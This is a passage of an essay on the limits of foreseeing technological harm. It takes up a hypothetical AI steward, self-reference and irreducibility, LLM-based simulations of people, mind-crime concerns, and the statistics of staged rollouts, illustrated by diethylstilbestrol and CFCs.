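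Wolpert builds the unanswerable question out of the device's own answer, and it has nothing to do with ozone or lead. He also proves that, for any single fact, some possible device can infer it. He remarks that the limits are often irrelevant, because people usually care about particular questions rather than every possible one. The theorem rules out a steward that is right about everything, but not one that is right about every chemical it ever releases.

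It could matter where people react to the steward's forecasts. Suppose the steward announces whether most people will use a new implant, and enough of them do the opposite out of defiance. Either announcement then makes itself false. Yet a forecaster can often escape by giving a number. Let *f* be the share of users that the steward announces and *s* the share that results:

$$s = 0.8 - 0.5f$$

If the steward announces that 80 per cent will use the implant, only 40 per cent will. If it announces 53.3 per cent, the forecast will be correct. Wolpert himself rejects an older claim that a prediction about someone's future cannot account for the effect of that person learning it. He thinks adaptive control theory, which engineers use for systems that respond to being steered, refutes this claim. The steward could also keep its forecast secret, but then nobody else could check it.

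### Systems that offer no shortcut

An astronomer can use a formula to calculate where a planet will be in a million years without tracing every orbit. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science*, contrasts such cases with systems whose outcome we can, in effect, find only by tracing every step, a property he calls computational irreducibility. Pollack, in *Stephen Wolfram On AI And Irreducible Complexity*, reports Wolfram as saying that even a superintelligence must face this limit.

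If Wolfram is right, a predictor can't skip any steps of an irreducible process, but a machine that performs those steps faster than nature does will still have the answer first. Irreducibility increases the computation a forecast requires, since the steward must represent everything that matters and follow all of it. Forecasting a whole society this way could take a very large amount of computation, and simulating people in that much detail raises moral problems too.

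Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of black or white cells that all update together in steps. Each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and the colours of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns black or white to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered 0 to 255. Some quickly settle into repetition, and others keep producing what looks like noise. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most of the complex-looking rules are irreducible.

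Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that forecasters seldom want every detail. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and searched for a new rule that would govern the blocks. Physicists call this coarse-graining. It succeeds if

$$C\left(f_A^{\,T t}\, a(0)\right) = f_B^{\,t}\, C\left(a(0)\right)$$

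where *a(0)* is the starting row, *f_A* the original rule, *f_B* the new rule, and *C* the operation that turns cells into blocks. *T* is the number of original steps in each step of the new rule. In words, running the original system and then blurring the result must give the same picture as blurring the start and then running the simpler system.

Rule 146, for example, produces seemingly random patterns. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black. A solid black stretch therefore loses one block at each end per step, so a stretch of *L* blocks has *L* − 2*t* left after *t* steps. We can calculate, without running the system, that a stretch of 101 blocks shrinks to a single block after 50 steps, which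 correspond to 150 steps of the original rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules, though the new rule was not always simpler than the old one. They didn't know whether they failed on the other 16 for a deep reason or only because their computers were too slow.

Some later accounts overstate this encouraging result. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system". Rule 110 is the important case because it was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to have been proved irreducible. They found that it never generates the pattern 01010, which can therefore appear only in the starting row. If one colours a five-cell block black when it contains that pattern and white otherwise, every block is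 white from the first step onwards. This forecast is always correct but gives almost no information, and they call it trivial themselves. Rule 146 gives a much more informative forecast, but nobody had proved that rule irreducible. They could construct an irreducible system with an informative coarse forecast only by putting two separate rules side by side and ignoring one. So irreducible systems can have predictable coarse features, but the experiment does not show that those features are usually the ones a forecaster wants.

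Ordinary physics gives better support. *Prediction* (2010) describes the roughly 10²⁵ molecules of air in an office, each on a chaotic path that nobody can predict beyond a few collisions. Anyone with a thermometer and some knowledge of the heating can still predict the room's temperature.

The blurring can discard details that matter to a steward. The forecast for rule 146 is always right about long black stretches, but it leaves out black runs of one or two cells. If the harm were in those short runs, a steward using this forecast would be right about everything it tracked and still miss the harm. Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the discarded details are redundant only relative to the features one has chosen to capture, and a steward deciding under ignorance does not know which features to choose. A model from the 1930s that treated the atmosphere as uniform air could have predicted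 correctly that CFCs would spread out and poison nobody, but it could not have represented chlorine in the stratosphere.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could list all the possible future states of the world. For a cellular automaton with a row of 300 cells, the list is easy to specify, since it is every arrangement of black and white cells. But it has 2³⁰⁰ entries, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, and no machine will ever go through them all. A steward could specify every possible state in this way and still not know which ones were harmful.

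### Facts that somebody has to measure

A steward can compute the consequences of what it already knows, but computation cannot supply the facts to start from. Clair Patterson could not have worked out from chemistry alone how much lead people's bodies held before industry. He needed samples from mummies and Greenland ice. A more intelligent geologist would have chosen better samples and needed fewer, but would still have needed some.

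Precision is a separate difficulty. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in the London Review of Books' *The Open Universe*, sets out Popper's point that a prediction can be only as accurate as one's knowledge of the present. Nobody can say in general how accurate that knowledge must be, because a vanishingly small difference at the start can lead to an indefinitely large one later. Suppose that errors in some system double every day:

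$$e(t) = e_0 \cdot 2^{t}$$

After ten days the error is 1,024 times what it was. Instruments a thousand times more precise would therefore add only about ten days of useful forecast, and another ten days would require instruments a million times more precise than the original ones. Maynard Smith also objects to Laplace on the ground that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the necessary information.

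This kind of sensitivity ruins forecasts of what will happen on a particular day. It matters less for the harms that worry a regulator, because most of them, such as the damage lead does to children, don't depend on such detail. A steward is more likely to lack general facts, such as what dose of a substance people can tolerate.

Some of those facts also take a long time to collect. To learn what 20 years of breathing a new fibre does to the lungs, a steward can wait 20 years or look for an early sign that predicts disease. To confirm that the sign is predictive, it needs long records of people who breathed something similar. It would have such records for a fibre much like asbestos, but not for a material unlike anything people have used before, so it might have to let some people use that material to find out.

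### Counting interactions

Technologies also act on one another, as lead does on the platinum in a catalytic converter. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of technologies. With *n* technologies there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} \text{ pairs} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6} \text{ triples}$$

so 1,000 technologies form 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Adding one more technology creates 1,000 new pairs and 499,500 new triples. If each triple needed a test lasting a year, and the steward ran a million tests at once, it would finish in about 166 years. The same programme for groups of four would take more than 41,000.

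There are too many combinations for a steward to test them all, but it may still be able to foresee the results. Nearly all the combinations are harmless, and no one needs a trial to know that zips don't interfere with telescopes. One general fact can also cover a great many combinations. A chemist who knows that lead ruins platinum catalysts can predict that leaded petrol will damage any platinum catalytic converter, whatever its make and whatever engine it is fitted to.

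If one triple in a million does serious harm, about 166 triples are harmful. If the steward's theories predict 99 per cent of these, it would miss one or two. But the 99 per cent figure is doubtful, because a theory can predict only harms whose mechanism it includes, and the mechanism by which CFCs destroy ozone was new to everyone.

### How bad the unforeseen harms might be

Perfect foresight is impossible, but none of these limits prevents a steward from foreseeing far more than people do. The histories of lead, asbestos and CFCs are mildly reassuring, because chaos, self-reference and irreducibility were not the reasons people missed those harms. A professor warned about lead before it went on sale, and the ozone reactions were ordinary chemistry. But people eventually traced these harms to their causes. If other technologies did damage in ways too complicated for anyone to trace, no history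 of it exists, so the record probably makes harm look more foreseeable than it is.

A serious harm can be hard to foresee because its cause may be very small, like the traces of chlorine that damaged the ozone layer. Even a very coarse picture of society would show a disaster affecting millions of people, but it could leave out the cause. None of the arguments above sets an upper limit on how much harm a detail left out of a forecast could cause.

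The length of the order matters too. Suppose a steward introduces ten technologies a year and fails to foresee a serious harm in one out of every 100,000. It would make such a mistake about once in 10,000 years, a better record than any human government's, but it would still make about 100 of them in a million years. Whether any of the 100 would be worse than leaded petrol is an open question. The steward's forecasts could not answer it, because these are the harms they miss. The steward would have to judge from how often, and how badly, earlier technologies had surprised it.

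## What could simulated societies show, and what would they cost?

A steward cannot foresee everything, but it could test a technology on a simulated society before any real person used it. With a good enough simulation, it would avoid the prediction horn of the dilemma.

### What the simulation would have to include

*The Science Fiction Science Method* quotes a remark that the novelist Frederik Pohl took from Isaac Asimov, that good science fiction should predict the traffic jam and not the car. To predict the traffic jams that followed the car of 1908, a simulation would need to include the car itself, with its engine and exhaust, and its users, who decide how often to drive and then move to houses they can reach only by car. It would also need the institutions that adapt, such as road builders, insurers, and shops that move out of town, and the later inventions that the car made worthwhile,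 such as leaded petrol.

An error in one part spreads to the others. Suppose a simulation gets each part right nine times in ten, provided that the parts before it are right. The chance that it gets all four right is

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

Leaded petrol is itself a device with users, institutions and later inventions, so if the simulation has to follow it too, the chance of getting all eight parts right falls to 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. A simulation that was 99 per cent reliable on each part would get all eight right 92 per cent of the time, so a steward has good reason to want very accurate parts.

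The device should be the easiest part to simulate, because engineers can test a prototype. Popper's argument implies that to simulate later inventions, the steward would have to make them itself. The remaining parts are the users and the institutions, which consist of people.

### How well machines simulate people now

Most research on simulated people uses large language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. A researcher gives the model a description of someone and tells it to answer a question as that person would.

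Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults in this way. An AI interviewer spent about two hours talking with each of them about their lives and opinions. They also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated these, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

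According to *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the simulations in the 2024 version of the study reproduced people's survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the 85 per cent is a ratio, not a rate of agreement, and gives about 70 per cent for simulations that knew only a person's demographic details.

The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic. Simulations based on both the interview and other survey answers matched 72.8 per cent of a person's answers, while people matched 79.5 per cent of their own when asked again. Guessing the most common answer to every question would have matched 59.3 per cent. The simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency.

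The simulations did worse on the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, they missed a player's choice by 0.29 on average, while guessing the average choice every time would have missed by 0.28. People's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. The simulated players were more rational than real ones, staying closer to the choice that earns the most money. Life stories helped the model predict what people would say but not what they would do with money at stake, and a steward mostly needs to predict what people will do.

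*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. It used "digital twins", language models that each had one person's survey answers in their instructions. The answers came from *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset for which Olivier Toubia and colleagues had asked over 2,000 Americans more than 500 questions each. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They then put the new studies' questions to the twins and compared the two sets of answers on 164 outcomes, from attitudes toward hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article.

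On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the twins scored 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 when given only demographic details and 0.734 when given no information about the person, while random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their humans averaged only 0.20. The average answer of all the twins differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, so it was roughly as accurate as an estimate from asking ten real people.

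Those twins ran on GPT-4.1, an older model, and some of their faults are smaller in newer simulations. Peng and colleagues found that a twin's answers were closer to the model's generic answers than to those of the person it simulated. Park and colleagues, using Claude Opus 5.5 and fuller information, found the reverse. Their simulations agreed with the person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. But they asked standard survey questions, whereas many of the mega-study's questions were new.

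Predicting a whole population is easier than predicting one person, because individual errors partly cancel. In *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (*Nature*, 2026), Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 simulate participants' responses in 70 American survey experiments, which covered 469 effects and 119,330 people. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, even for studies that were not yet public when the model's training data ended. An earlier working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, put the correlation at 0.85. However, the model systematically overestimated the size of the effects. It could often predict which of two messages would persuade more people, but not how many either would persuade.

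Results for opinions are also good. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error by the share of respondents who would have to change their answers for the simulated and real distributions to match. On new questions, that share was 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

A superintelligent steward would have far better models than these, so the more useful evidence is about which errors shrink as models grow. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) tested 85 models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ computing operations. More computation improved predictions of opinions, of behaviour in experiments, and of how people's answers change over the years. But when the researchers measured plain accuracy in larger models, it rose more slowly for the forecasts over time. Those forecasts, which predicted someone's answers in 2019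 from answers going back to 1986, are the closest of the three tasks to what a steward needs. Larger models were also no better at reproducing certain human biases, such as aversion to risk. These are small models by current standards, and a superintelligence could presumably learn how people misjudge risks, but it would still need records of enough people doing so.

### From simulated people to simulated societies

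Researchers have already built societies of many simulated people. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) lists examples, including a universal basic income in a society of more than 10,000 simulated people. Such societies are hard to check. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes many studies for offering a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism and doing little to measure how much their results vary between runs.

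Simulated people's answers tend to vary less than real people's, which could do a lot of damage at this scale. In 154 of the mega-study's 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' did. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a review of 21 simulation studies, finds the same tendency and reports that most studies check only whether the averages match.

An example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why the variation between people matters. Suppose each of 100 people will get a new implant once enough others have. The first needs no other users, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person gets the implant, which persuades the second, then the third, until all 100 have it. On average, they need 49.5 other users. Now suppose a simulator gets this average right but makes people too alike, so that everyone needs between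 40 and 59 others. Nobody in the simulation goes first, so it predicts no users for an implant that everyone would in fact get.

### Putting real people into simulated futures

A steward could also simulate the technology and study how real people respond to it. Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon call this "science fiction science". They recruit people, immerse them in a simulation of a future technology, vary one feature at a time between groups, and record what the participants think and do. They propose it as a way to predict a technology's effects early enough to escape the Collingridge dilemma.

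Their example is the driverless car. Starting in 2016, they asked people whom such a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. As citizens, people wanted cars that save as many lives as possible, but as customers they wanted cars that put passengers first. One of these studies, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions worldwide. Other researchers have used virtual reality, and some have given participants a robot boss whose decisions came from experimenters watching on cameras.

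The three name several ways the results could mislead. People may be bad at imagining how they would behave with an unfamiliar device. The imitation may differ from the technology that eventually arrives, as happened about 20 years ago when researchers surveyed people about boosting the brain with nanotechnology. Society may also change in the meantime, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

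They therefore recommend applying the method to technologies that have reached at least a small prototype, to effects that appear quickly, and to changes of moderate size. An experiment can measure whether parents would accept choosing an embryo's traits, but hardly the stigma that would later attach to the traits parents avoid. So the method eases the dilemma where it was already mildest and helps least with slow or sweeping effects.

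A steward could ease these limits by building a working device instead of an imitation, and a whole town for people to use it in. But if it kept them there for 30 years, it would be introducing the real technology on a small scale. Even then, later users might judge the result by standards that the technology had changed.

### Checking a simulator in advance

The steward can only check a simulator's accuracy by comparing its predictions with what happens. It can do this for technologies already in use, but it needs the simulator for technologies that are not yet in use. If it waited for people to use a technology, it would lose the advantage of simulating it.

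The usual answer is to test a simulator on known cases and trust it on similar ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that success on known cases does not guarantee success on others. They cite a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts of the same results. The known cases may also have been in the model's training data. People tend to keep whatever option is preselected for them, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this "default effect" strongly in a classic, published experiment but not in a newly designed one.

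How well a simulation's accuracy carries over to a new case depends on how different that case is from earlier ones. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three families of games, in which people contributed to a shared fund, bargained, or requested sums of money. A language model was given descriptions of players based on features of their past behaviour. The best single-feature descriptions improved its predictions for new players under new rules, as long as the game belonged to the same family. When descriptions from one family were used to simulate another, the gains were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no description. Simulation would probably work better for a new model of car, which resembles a familiar game with new rules, than it would have for the first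 car, which was closer to a different game.

Hullman and colleagues explain how a test can offer a real guarantee. A researcher lists every case of interest, draws some at random, and measures the simulator's errors on those, which gives a fair estimate of its errors across the whole list. A steward can't do this for its future technologies because it can't observe their outcomes in advance.

The steward could test the simulator on history. It would train a simulator only on records from before 1922, have it predict the effects of leaded petrol, and repeat this for thousands of other past technologies. Nobody has run a test this demanding, and a simulator that passed it would deserve a good deal of trust. But the steward would have only what people of the time wrote down, and the results would be less informative about new technologies the more these differed from the old ones.

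Small errors in a simulation can reverse its verdict. Suppose that 11 per cent of people with a certain implant become depressed, compared with 10 per cent of people without it. A simulator predicts 9.5 and 10.5 per cent respectively. Each prediction is off by at most 1.5 points, but together they imply that the implant prevents depression. Hullman and colleagues warn that high overall accuracy can conceal errors like these, which differ between the groups being compared.

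Using the simulator to approve or reject technologies also distorts the evidence about its accuracy. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) note in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* that nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. If a steward simulates 1,000 technologies, approves 900 and rejects 100, it will eventually learn which of the 900 do harm, but it can't learn how many of the 100 were harmless without releasing some that it believes to be dangerous. Its record will therefore include wrong approvals but no wrong rejections, and correcting the simulator from that record alone would tend to make it more and more cautious.

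### Simulated people who might be harmed

The obvious way to make a simulator more trustworthy on unfamiliar technologies is to copy the processes behind people's behavior in more detail, instead of relying on patterns from familiar cases. But if simulated people are detailed enough to react as real people do, and for the same reasons, they may also be able to suffer. They would then have moral status, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake.

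The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this danger "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined an AI that creates trillions of conscious simulations to learn about human psychology, exposes them to various situations, and destroys them once it has nothing more to learn from them. If a steward tested leaded petrol on conscious simulated children, it would poison them to learn whether the petrol was harmful. A conclusive simulation would then amount to deploying the technology on persons.

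The argument has two weak points. A predictor does not always have to reproduce what it predicts, just as a doctor knows that a burn will hurt without feeling the pain. There is also little reason to think that a digital twin filling in a survey is a second person. However, the doctor knows about burns because many people have been burned. Such shortcuts are least reliable for effects that nobody has experienced, so a steward that wanted certainty would be pushed towards more detailed simulations.

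The other weak point is the assumption that a detailed simulation would feel anything. The philosopher John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which does not make anyone wet. Others think that a mind is a pattern of information processing, so a faithful copy of the pattern would also be a mind. Nobody has settled this question, and the steward might have to act without knowing the answer.

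It could weigh the harm by the probability *q* that simulated people have moral status. Suppose it tests 20 fuel additives, with ten runs for each to even out chance and a million simulated people in each run. That makes 200 million simulated people. If half the additives are as bad as lead, the steward poisons 100 million of them, and the expected number of victims is

$$q \times 100 \text{ million}$$

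At *q* = 0.1, this is 10 million. Releasing one bad additive in a country of 100 million people would harm ten times as many, and would go on to harm their children, so the simulation is still the better choice. But every harmful design the steward tests, including those it would have rejected after a small trial, adds simulated victims. If the steward screened technologies this way for a million years, these victims might greatly outnumber the real people it protected.

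The steward could not ask simulated people for consent without telling them that their world was a test, and knowing this might stop them from behaving like real users. When the test ended, the steward would have to end their lives, pause them indefinitely, or keep their world running at its own expense.

### Designs that can leak

A steward that invents technologies before they are used ends up with a stock of dangerous designs, and simulating them adds a detailed account of the harm each one does.

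Someone might steal from this library, or the steward might use it. If the library held 10,000 designs, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking in a given year, one would leak about every ten years. The steward could delete each design after rejecting it, but it would need to keep a description to recognise the same idea later. A description detailed enough to catch similar designs would reveal much of the original.

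The simulator is also dangerous. Luo and colleagues give the example of simulating a crowd at a large event, which can help planners find better escape routes or help an attacker do the most damage. Park and colleagues paid each participant 60 dollars for the interview and the first round of questions. At that price, a steward could interview 300 million people for 18 billion dollars, then test any order on their simulated copies until it found the version they resisted least. People would be right to fear such a simulator even if the steward said it was only for testing refrigerants.

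### One simulator, the same error

A steward that relies on a single simulator repeats its blind spots in every decision. Let the error in the estimated worth of technology *i* be

$$e_i = b + n_i$$

where *b* is a bias common to all its estimates and *n_i* is an error peculiar to that technology. Over 1,000 technologies, independent errors of about 10 units each mostly cancel and leave a total of around 316. A common bias of only 1 unit adds up to 1,000.

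The mega-study found this kind of bias. Digital twins gave more accepting answers about hiring by algorithm than the people they simulated, and rated online targeting as less of an intrusion on privacy. A steward that asked such twins about a series of monitoring technologies would probably underestimate how much people minded each one.

Choosing among technologies makes the problem worse. If the steward picks its simulator's ten best out of 1,000, it selects partly for merit and partly for *n_i*, so it will tend to pick technologies that the simulator overrates. Using several simulators would help if they made different errors. Peng and colleagues tried other base models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, but none made the twins more than modestly accurate. A steward could do better by training simulators on different records and letting other people run them, though it would then have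 to share the designs.

### Coarser simulations

A steward can avoid some of these drawbacks by simulating less. It could discover that CFCs destroy ozone by modeling the atmosphere, without simulating any people. For lead, it could model how the metal reaches the blood and then use what doctors know about poisoned workers. Many of the worst harms on record are physical or chemical, so this approach would have caught a good part of them without risk to any simulated mind, though the steward would still have needed each technology's design.

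Where people's behaviour matters, the steward could model it with simple rules, such as "people drive less when petrol costs more". Nobody thinks that a rule can suffer. However, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) explains that rule-based models capture overall patterns but struggle to reproduce how individuals respond to their circumstances. The steward could instead simulate people in detail for a few minutes at a time, which would limit any suffering but miss everything that takes years to develop.

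The main weakness of a simulated society, as of any coarse forecast, is that it omits whatever its designer did not think to include. *The Science Fiction Science Method* suggests that if researchers had simulated social media before it existed, they might have seen people comparing themselves with others and losing self-esteem. A model with rules for posting and reading, but none for envy, could have predicted the number of users perfectly and still missed this harm. A few hundred volunteers using a mock-up might have revealed the harm within weeks, and unlike simulated people, they could have agreed to take part and left when they liked.

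## What does staged rollout reveal, and what does it miss?

In a staged rollout, a steward lets a few real people use a new technology and watches what happens to them, instead of simulating them. If they come to no harm, it offers the technology to progressively larger groups, deciding after each stage whether to continue, change the technology or stop. This provides real evidence while the technology is still easy to withdraw.

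In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) also prefers gradual introduction as an answer to Collingridge. He writes that most attempts to deal with the dilemma try to anticipate effects better, but that anticipation usually leaves some surprises. He would rather treat each new technology as an experiment on society and run the experiment properly. The idea comes partly from Lindblom and partly from Popper, who wanted reformers to try changes in a limited part of society and learn from their errors.

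### Stages, measurements and stopping rules

Suppose the stages contain 100 people, then 10,000, 1 million, 100 million and finally all 10 billion. In the early stages, the steward randomly assigns volunteers to get the technology or join a comparison group. Without the comparison group, it couldn't tell whether the technology caused a harm or the harm would have happened anyway.

The steward should decide in advance which results would end the trial, because anyone who has put years of work into a technology can find reasons to ignore a bad result. But the stopping rule has to allow for chance. Suppose the steward checks once a month and stops if the users are doing worse by a margin that chance alone would produce one time in 20. If the monthly results are independent, a harmless technology has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one of the first 20 checks. A stricter margin would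 prevent most of these false alarms, but it would also let a real harm continue for longer.

Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that introducing a technology is a genuine experiment only if someone monitors its effects closely and can stop it. For a new fuel, this would mean paying to keep the old fuel's refineries in working order throughout the trial. According to *Editors’ Overview*, which introduces a set of papers on the subject, Kroes also thinks that "control" loses its usual meaning in such experiments. Nobody can change one thing in a town and hold the rest constant, as a chemist can with the ingredients in a flask.

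### What a harmless pilot proves

Imagine that 10,000 people use an implant for a year and none of them comes to harm. If each user independently runs a risk *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 10,000 times. The largest risk that would still give a clean result one time in 20 is the *p* for which

$$(1-p)^{10{,}000} = 0.05 \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000}$$

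By the statisticians' "rule of three", if a pilot harms none of its *n* participants, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3/*n*. For a pilot of 10,000 people, that bound is 3 in 10,000, which would mean 3 million people harmed among 10 billion users. The pilot's result is consistent with that number and with zero.

The same rule gives the best argument for stages. If *n* people come through unharmed and the next group is *k* times as large, the expected number of people harmed in the next group is at most about

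$$\frac{3}{n} \times kn = 3k$$

The bound is 300 people with hundredfold steps and 30 with tenfold steps, however large the groups have become. By choosing the step size, the steward can choose roughly how many casualties to risk before its next decision. It can't reduce that number to zero, and the bound sometimes fails. If the steward tested 1,000 implants that each carried a risk of 3 in 10,000, about 50 of them would pass their pilots with no cases.

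Harms that resemble common illnesses are harder to find. Suppose 1 per cent of people get a certain illness each year, and the implant raises this to 1.1 per cent. The steward should expect 110 cases a year among 10,000 users and 100 in a comparison group of the same size. But two such counts typically differ by about 14 through chance alone, so the steward couldn't tell whether the implant caused the ten extra cases. To detect the difference reliably, it would need nearly 200,000 people in each group. Among 10 billion users, the same increase would mean 10 million extra cases a year.

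A pilot also provides little evidence about rare kinds of people. If one person in 1,000 has a gene that reacts badly with the implant, a pilot of 10,000 people includes about ten of them. Even if all ten stay well, the upper bound on the risk for people with this gene is 26 per cent.

All of this assumes that the steward measures the right thing. A trial of leaded petrol that counted only deaths and hospital visits could have missed slight damage to children's minds. A steward could record everything it can measure, but if it compares 10,000 measures and flags any difference large enough to occur by chance only one time in 20, it will flag about 500 on a harmless technology. It can recheck those 500 in a second stage with a new group, where only about 25 will differ by chance, and a third group would leave one or two. This would still miss harms that nobody measures or that appear after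 the measuring stops.

### Harms that take years: diethylstilbestrol

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from 1938 to 1971 to prevent miscarriage and premature labour, according to the case report *A complete durable response of vaginal clear cell carcinoma with pembrolizumab*. In the 1960s, a cluster of women aged 15 to 22 turned out to have a vaginal cancer. This was surprising because vaginal cancers are rare and mostly affect women over 50. These women's mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them. *Cancer of the vagina* (2021) credits Herbst and colleagues with describing this link in 1971, 33 years after the first prescriptions. By then, between 2 and 4 million women had taken the drug, according to an estimate cited in *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women* by White, Weir and colleagues (2022).

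A pilot with 10,000 pregnant women, who would have had about 5,000 daughters, would have been large enough to discover this. The case report puts the risk at about 1 in 750 exposed daughters, which implies six or seven cancers in the pilot. A follow-up of 4,822 exposed daughters, which White and colleagues also cite, found four cases, which suggests a lower risk. But only 0.15 cases would have been expected at the ordinary risk, so even four were conspicuous. To find the cancers, though, researchers would have had to run the pilot for about 20 years and check the daughters, who had never taken the drug themselves. A trial that followed only the mothers would have missed the cancers, even if it had followed them for the rest of their lives.

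The risk may also have continued past youth. A study of the cases on an American register found a second, smaller peak at age 42. White and colleagues compared women born between 1947 and 1971, when American doctors most often prescribed DES, with women born earlier. The later group had more of these cancers in every age band from 40 to 69 except 55 to 59. This evidence is weak, because the researchers knew when the women were born but not whose mothers had taken DES, and many of the differences could be due to chance. Even so, people were still learning about the drug's effects 84 years after it was first prescribed.

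While the steward waits for a delayed harm to appear, use of the technology may grow. If use doubles every *T* years and the harm takes *D* years to show, then by the time the first victims fall ill, the number of people exposed has grown by a factor of

$$2^{D/T}$$

If the number of people exposed doubles every two years and the harm takes ten years to appear, that number grows by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 during the delay. If a single exposure does the damage, only one in 32 of the eventual victims is ill at that point. Withdrawing the technology the same day would be too late for the other 31. With a delay of 20 years, as with DES, the factor would be 1,024.

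The steward can avoid this growth by holding each stage at a fixed size until the delay has passed. Going from 10,000 users to 10 billion in hundredfold steps would require three waits, or 60 years if each lasts 20. Tenfold steps would put fewer people at risk but take 120 years. The steward can wait that long, but either delay is too long for the people alive at the time. If the technology is a medicine that would save a million lives a year once everyone had it, nearly 60 million people it could have saved would die during the 60-year rollout. The steward would also have to know how long to wait, which it doesn't know for a harm it has never seen.

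Tests on short-lived animals might shorten the wait for delayed harms to appear. A mouse's daughters grow up in weeks, so tests on mice could have provided an early warning about the drug DES if researchers had examined the daughters and if mice and people reacted alike.

### When inventions arrive faster than evidence

In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI capable of replacing human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect mathematics and computer science to advance fastest, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to advance less. They also think that learning by trial and error over human lifetimes would be too slow for institutions to keep up. To illustrate this, they imagine the technological change of the last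 hundred years happening to people who were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

If invention sped up tenfold, children would still take 20 years to grow up, and a forest would take as long as ever to recover from a pollutant. If adoption sped up tenfold too, a technology that would have doubled its users every two years would double them about every ten weeks. It would go from 10,000 users to 10 billion in about four years, and a harm with a ten-year delay would first appear six years after that.

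A steward does not have to allow this, since nobody can force it to release anything. But if its researchers keep inventing at the faster rate during a 20-year pilot, they will produce what would once have been 200 years' worth of technology. The product that finally passes will be long out of date, and its replacements will be untested. People would have to live either with technologies far behind what the steward could build or with ones whose slow effects nobody had seen. The first option is defensible because an old technology with a good record still does its job, but people give up more benefits as the gap grows.

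### Harms that depend on total use

Some harms hardly exist until a great many people use a technology. The first 10,000 refrigerators containing CFCs could not have damaged the ozone layer enough for anyone to notice, however long people had watched them. For a simple case, let the harm to each person grow in proportion to the number of users *n*, and set it at 1 when all 10 billion use the technology:

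$$h(n) = \frac{n}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

Suppose a technology will eventually have 10 billion users, and the harm to each person grows in proportion to the number of users. In a pilot of 10,000, the harm per person is a millionth of its eventual level. If the steward's instruments can detect a hundredth of that level, it will notice nothing until 100 million people are users. It can still stop the rollout then, with 99 per cent of the harm yet to come, so staged rollout works fairly well against effects that grow smoothly.

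Staged rollouts are bad at revealing thresholds. A road that can carry 2,000 cars an hour has no queue at 1,900, but at 2,100 the queue grows by 100 cars every hour. A planner who watched traffic rise from 20 cars an hour to 1,900 would have seen good results at every stage until the queue began.

A technology's effect on each user can also depend on how many other people use it. If a few students take a drug that improves memory, they win places at the best universities. If every student takes it, there are still only as many places as before, and every student has the side effects. A pilot would therefore make the drug look much better than it would be in general use. A pilot can also make a technology look less useful than it would become. A trial of the telephone with ten subscribers would have been disappointing, because each of them could have called only nine people.

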